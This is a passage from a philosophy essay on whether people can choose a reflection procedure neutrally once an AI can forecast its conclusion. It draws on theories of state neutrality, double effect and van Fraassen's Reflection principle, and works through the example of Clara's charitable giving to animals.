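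The first four premises are claims of fact. Philosophers disagree about the first because nobody has run the procedures, and simulations of deliberation are still too poor to support the second. The third depends partly on what people decide to do, since they could commit to a procedure before any forecast exists. Under Yudkowsky's and Christiano's proposals, the AI itself has to forecast, but people could still commit without seeing its forecast. The fourth describes humanity today, but a forecast might reduce the disagreement, because someone who regards a procedure as authoritative has a reason to change her mind when she learns its conclusion.

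The fifth premise is philosophical, and better forecasting could not settle it. In one sense it is clearly true. Clara's brother David can back the quiet year of reflection knowing that it will send 25% of her money to animals and that the year that starts in a slaughterhouse would send 55%. If he gets his way, he has knowingly brought about the smaller share. But showing that his reasons are not neutral requires the stronger claim that he must be backing the quiet year because of the smaller share.

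### Effect, aim and justification

Political philosophers separated these two claims while arguing about whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, or views about what makes a life worth living. Patten defines three kinds of neutrality that they have discussed. A policy breaks one of these, neutrality of effects, if it makes one conception more successful than it would be under some baseline and the state does not help rival conceptions to the same degree. His measure of success, adapted from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, covers both how many people hold a conception and how easily they can live by it.

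A policy breaks neutrality of aim if the state adopts it to make a conception of the good more or less successful. Arneson's *Neutrality and Utility* (1990) describes religious tolerance as a state's refusal to pursue policies aimed at favouring one sect. A policy breaks neutrality of justification if the state's fundamental reason for it includes a judgement about a conception's value. Charles Larmore's *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987) defends a principle of this kind, under which officials must be able to justify a decision without claiming that one way of life is intrinsically better than another.

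Suppose a trustee must approve one of Clara's two years and knows both forecasts. She approves the quiet year, and the table lists three possible reasons.

| Her reason for approving the quiet year | Effect | Aim | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks animals matter little and wants them to get less | Not neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral |
| She wants animals to get 25% because a larger share would start a family lawsuit | Not neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |
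| The other year would cost more than the family can afford | Not neutral | Neutral | Neutral |

The effect is the same in every row, and it would be the same without a forecast. If neutrality means neutrality of effects, nobody has ever chosen neutrally between procedures that lead to different conclusions, and the forecast only makes this obvious. Few liberals require the state to be neutral in this sense. Will Kymlicka argued in 1989 that ordinary freedoms have unequal effects, and Patten, following him, notes that boring and unpopular ways of life do worse when the law lets people leave them.

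The trustee has the same forecasts in every row, but her aim and justification vary, so the forecasts alone cannot make either one non-neutral. The stronger version of the fifth premise is true only if nobody could ever be in the position described in the last row.

### Foreseeing a result without choosing for it

People often foresee a result of their action but act for a different reason. A doctor prescribes a painkiller knowing it will make her patient drowsy, though she would gladly prescribe one that didn't. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, relies on the difference between what a person intends and what she merely foresees.

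Brennan and Buchanan give an example from tennis. Player A leads 5–4 in the final set and B is about to serve when midnight strikes on New Year's Eve. The sport's governing body has already decided, by its accepted procedures, to raise the net by a foot from that moment, which hurts B. Brennan and Buchanan argue that the umpire would act unjustly if he left the net where it was, because B would get an undeserved advantage. An umpire who raises the net can see that he is helping A, but he raises it because the rule requires it.

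People find the umpire's reason easy to believe because he did not choose the date and has no stake in the match. People choosing a reflection procedure have both a choice and a stake. Brennan and Buchanan give another example, in which the stake is very large. They suggest that a "manifestly guilty man" might see merit in a fully proper trial even though everyone knows how it will end. They also think that an innocent man convicted by a jury might take some comfort in knowing his trial was fair. They conclude that in both cases the process matters as well as the outcome.

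The guilty man will be convicted with or without a proper trial, so under the value formula his preference depends on the value he puts on the trial itself. The example shows that a person can have a reason to endorse a procedure whose result is certain. But it doesn't test the fifth premise, because the man's options all lead to the same verdict.

A harder version would let the defendant choose between two respectable courts. One excludes confessions that the police obtained without a lawyer present and will acquit him, while the other admits them and will convict him. If he picks the first and cites the right to a lawyer, his reason is good, but nobody can tell whether he chose because of it. If he picks the second because he thinks a court should hear all the evidence, he has foreseen his conviction and chosen for another reason. Few defendants would do this, but it is possible, so the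 stronger version of the fifth premise is false.

David prefers the quiet year because of its forecast outcome, so he would change sides if the forecasts were swapped, while the trustee who worries about cost would not. But as with La Russa's defence of the Italian rule, nobody can observe both versions of the choice, and people may be wrong about what they would have done.

### When nobody can check the reasons

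A defender of the impossibility argument could give up the claim that neutral reasons are impossible and say instead that nobody can tell them from rationalisation. Suppose Clara and David agree that a good year of reflection should be calm and well informed, and agree on how each year scores out of ten.

| | Calm | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 8 | 5 |
| Year that starts in a slaughterhouse | 3 | 9 |

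If calm counts for half of the total score, the quiet year wins by 6.5 to 6. If it counts for 40%, the other year wins by 6.6 to 6.2. No fact shows whether 40% or 50% is right. If David sincerely feels that calm matters a little more, the process reasons will favour the result he wants, and he may not know that the forecast influenced him.

Judgements about reflection can also depend on the values in dispute. Clara might think her horror at a slaughterhouse helps her see how much the animals' suffering matters, while David thinks it clouds her judgement. Their disagreement about whether the year is a good procedure is then partly a disagreement about animals. Rules of evidence raise similar problems, but people can at least agree that a trial should convict the guilty.

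Brennan and Buchanan allow outcomes to influence the choice of rules. They write that people designing a constitution from nothing should prefer the rule that produces the preferred set of outcomes. They also accept that a process can become unacceptable because of the pattern of outcomes it produces. They make an exception for markets, whose results nobody knows until traders discover them. Choosing market rules for their outcomes would require a forecaster with all the creative imagination now spread among the traders. The exception therefore rests on ignorance of outcomes, and an AI that could predict deliberation might remove that ignorance for reflection procedures.

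If Clara refused to look at the forecasts, she would still have some idea of what that choice might lead to. She may already suspect that the quiet year is worse for animals, and if David has read the forecasts, her refusal lets him propose whichever year suits him. And if the sealed forecast showed that one of the years would leave her indifferent to all suffering, she would have been careless not to read it. So she needs a good reason to stay ignorant, just as she needs one to choose a year.

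These objections show that a chooser often cannot prove to others, or even to herself, that her reasons are neutral, though she may still have neutral reasons. Between rivals, the lack of proof still causes much of the harm, because David has to decide whether to trust Clara's reasons without being able to see them.

A forecast can also supply evidence of good faith. If David supports the slaughterhouse year after learning that it will lead to 55%, he cannot be rationalising his wish to give animals less. His support would have been much weaker evidence before the forecast, when he had no reason to expect that year to go against him. He might have another motive, such as keeping the peace with his sister, but an endorsement from someone who expects to lose is still more convincing than one given in ignorance. The forecast also reduces the number of people willing to endorse the procedure.

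### Equal treatment instead of neutral motives

Neutral motives might not be enough even if people could verify them. Patten imagines legislators who have no idea whether any religion is true, but make the majority's church official because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their aim and justification are neutral by his definitions, yet most people would say the state has taken sides.

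Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires state policies to accommodate rival conceptions equally. In his example, a council opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the softball players get their games and the cricketers probably never find enough people for a match. The council could have foreseen this, but it still treated the two groups alike because it gave both the same right to use the field.

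People can check whether a reflection procedure treats both sides equally without knowing anybody's motives, and forecasting its outcome doesn't change whether it passes. Clara's reading list could give each side the same number of pages and equally able defenders. The slaughterhouse year fails the test because it gives only one side a month of direct experience. Adding a month in a hospital for poor patients would correct this. David could then endorse the year knowing roughly where it would lead, because both sides would have the same chance to persuade Clara.

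Equal treatment narrows the choice of procedure but usually leaves more than one option, and so some room for rationalisation. The two months could come in either order, and the order might affect Clara's conclusion. People would also have to agree on what counts as a side, since someone who cares about wild animals but not farm animals might want a month for her own view.

Patten treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other considerations can outweigh. He bases it on the idea that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own conceptions of the good, and he would not extend neutral treatment to conceptions that deny others this opportunity. If people endorse a reflection procedure on similar grounds, a forecast could give them a legitimate reason to withdraw their endorsement. For example, they could reject a procedure that would end with one group suppressing all the others,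 even if that group were their own.

### One person with no rival

The argument seems not to apply to someone choosing how to reflect on her own values, because nobody disagrees with her about the conclusion. Suppose Clara needs no one's consent. She would give animals 15% today, and an accurate forecast shows that she would give them 25% after the quiet year.

Few writers have asked directly what such a forecast would do to Clara's endorsement of the year. Gloor comes close when he notes that people can't carry out an ideal reflection now but can narrow down where it would lead. He thinks this is worth doing when the clarity gained outweighs the delay. He also notes that someone who intends to guard her present convictions already knows roughly where she will end up. Yudkowsky considered forecasts of humanity's reflection mainly as a threat to agreement between rivals, a problem Clara doesn't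 have.

Philosophers have discussed a similar question about belief in more detail. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which says that if a person is certain she will hold an opinion with a particular degree of confidence tomorrow, she should hold it with that confidence today. Similar reasoning applies to Clara if she trusts the quiet year to improve her judgement. In that case 25% is already the best answer she has, and she would have no good reason to keep to 15%. The forecast gives her the year's answer in advance without undermining her endorsement of the year.

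David Christensen's *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) uses a drug that makes people confident they can fly as a counterexample to van Fraassen's principle. Someone who knows she is about to take the drug should not start believing now that she can fly. A forecast of her future opinion gives her reason to adopt it now only if she expects whatever changes her opinion to make her a better judge.

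The forecast can also be evidence about the process. Suppose Clara is 90% sure that the quiet year would improve her judgement, and thinks that otherwise it would corrupt it. She thinks she would end up giving animals nothing after 2% of improving years and 50% of corrupting ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 900 would be improving years, and 18 of those would end with her giving nothing. The other 100 would be corrupting years, and 50 of those would end that way. If the forecast is that she will give nothing, the chance that the year is an improving one drops from 90% to 18 in 68, or about 26%. She then has good reason to withdraw her endorsement, even though she isn't competing with anyone.

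This reasoning can also protect her mistakes. A slave owner who learned that honest reflection would turn him into an abolitionist might conclude that the reflection must be faulty. If Clara decides in advance that every surprising conclusion is a sign of corruption, reflection can only confirm what she already thinks. She needs evidence about the quality of the process that doesn't depend on its conclusion, such as whether it would correct her factual errors.

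Clara may want to go through with the year even when she trusts the forecast, because it gives her a number but no understanding of why that number is right. Alison Hills argued in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that a person who simply takes somebody's word on a moral question lacks a valuable understanding of the reasons. Clara would be taking the word of her future self. She may therefore value the year as the guilty man values his trial, though knowing the result might affect how she thinks along the way.

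Her position is harder if she also learns that the slaughterhouse year would lead her to 55%. If one answer is right for her, at least one of the years must lead her to a wrong one. She can look for the error, or settle on a figure between 25% and 55% if she trusts both years equally. If only her own attitudes make an answer right, and both years are equally good by her own standards, then choosing a year means choosing her values, as Carlsmith's argument suggested. Neutrality doesn't forbid that choice, because nobody else's values are at stake.

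Her future self may also turn out to be a rival. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He expects his socialist ideals to fade as he gets older, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. Because he predicts that his opinions will change, he tries to stop himself from acting on the new ones.

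The nobleman's precaution makes sense if comfort and habit will change his mind, but not if he will discover that the gift would ruin the peasants. A forecast of what he will think doesn't distinguish these cases. Clara's 25% forecast is incomplete in the same way, because either better arguments or a friend's steady pressure might change her mind during the quiet year. She needs to know what would change it to decide whether the forecast is a reason for or against the quiet year.
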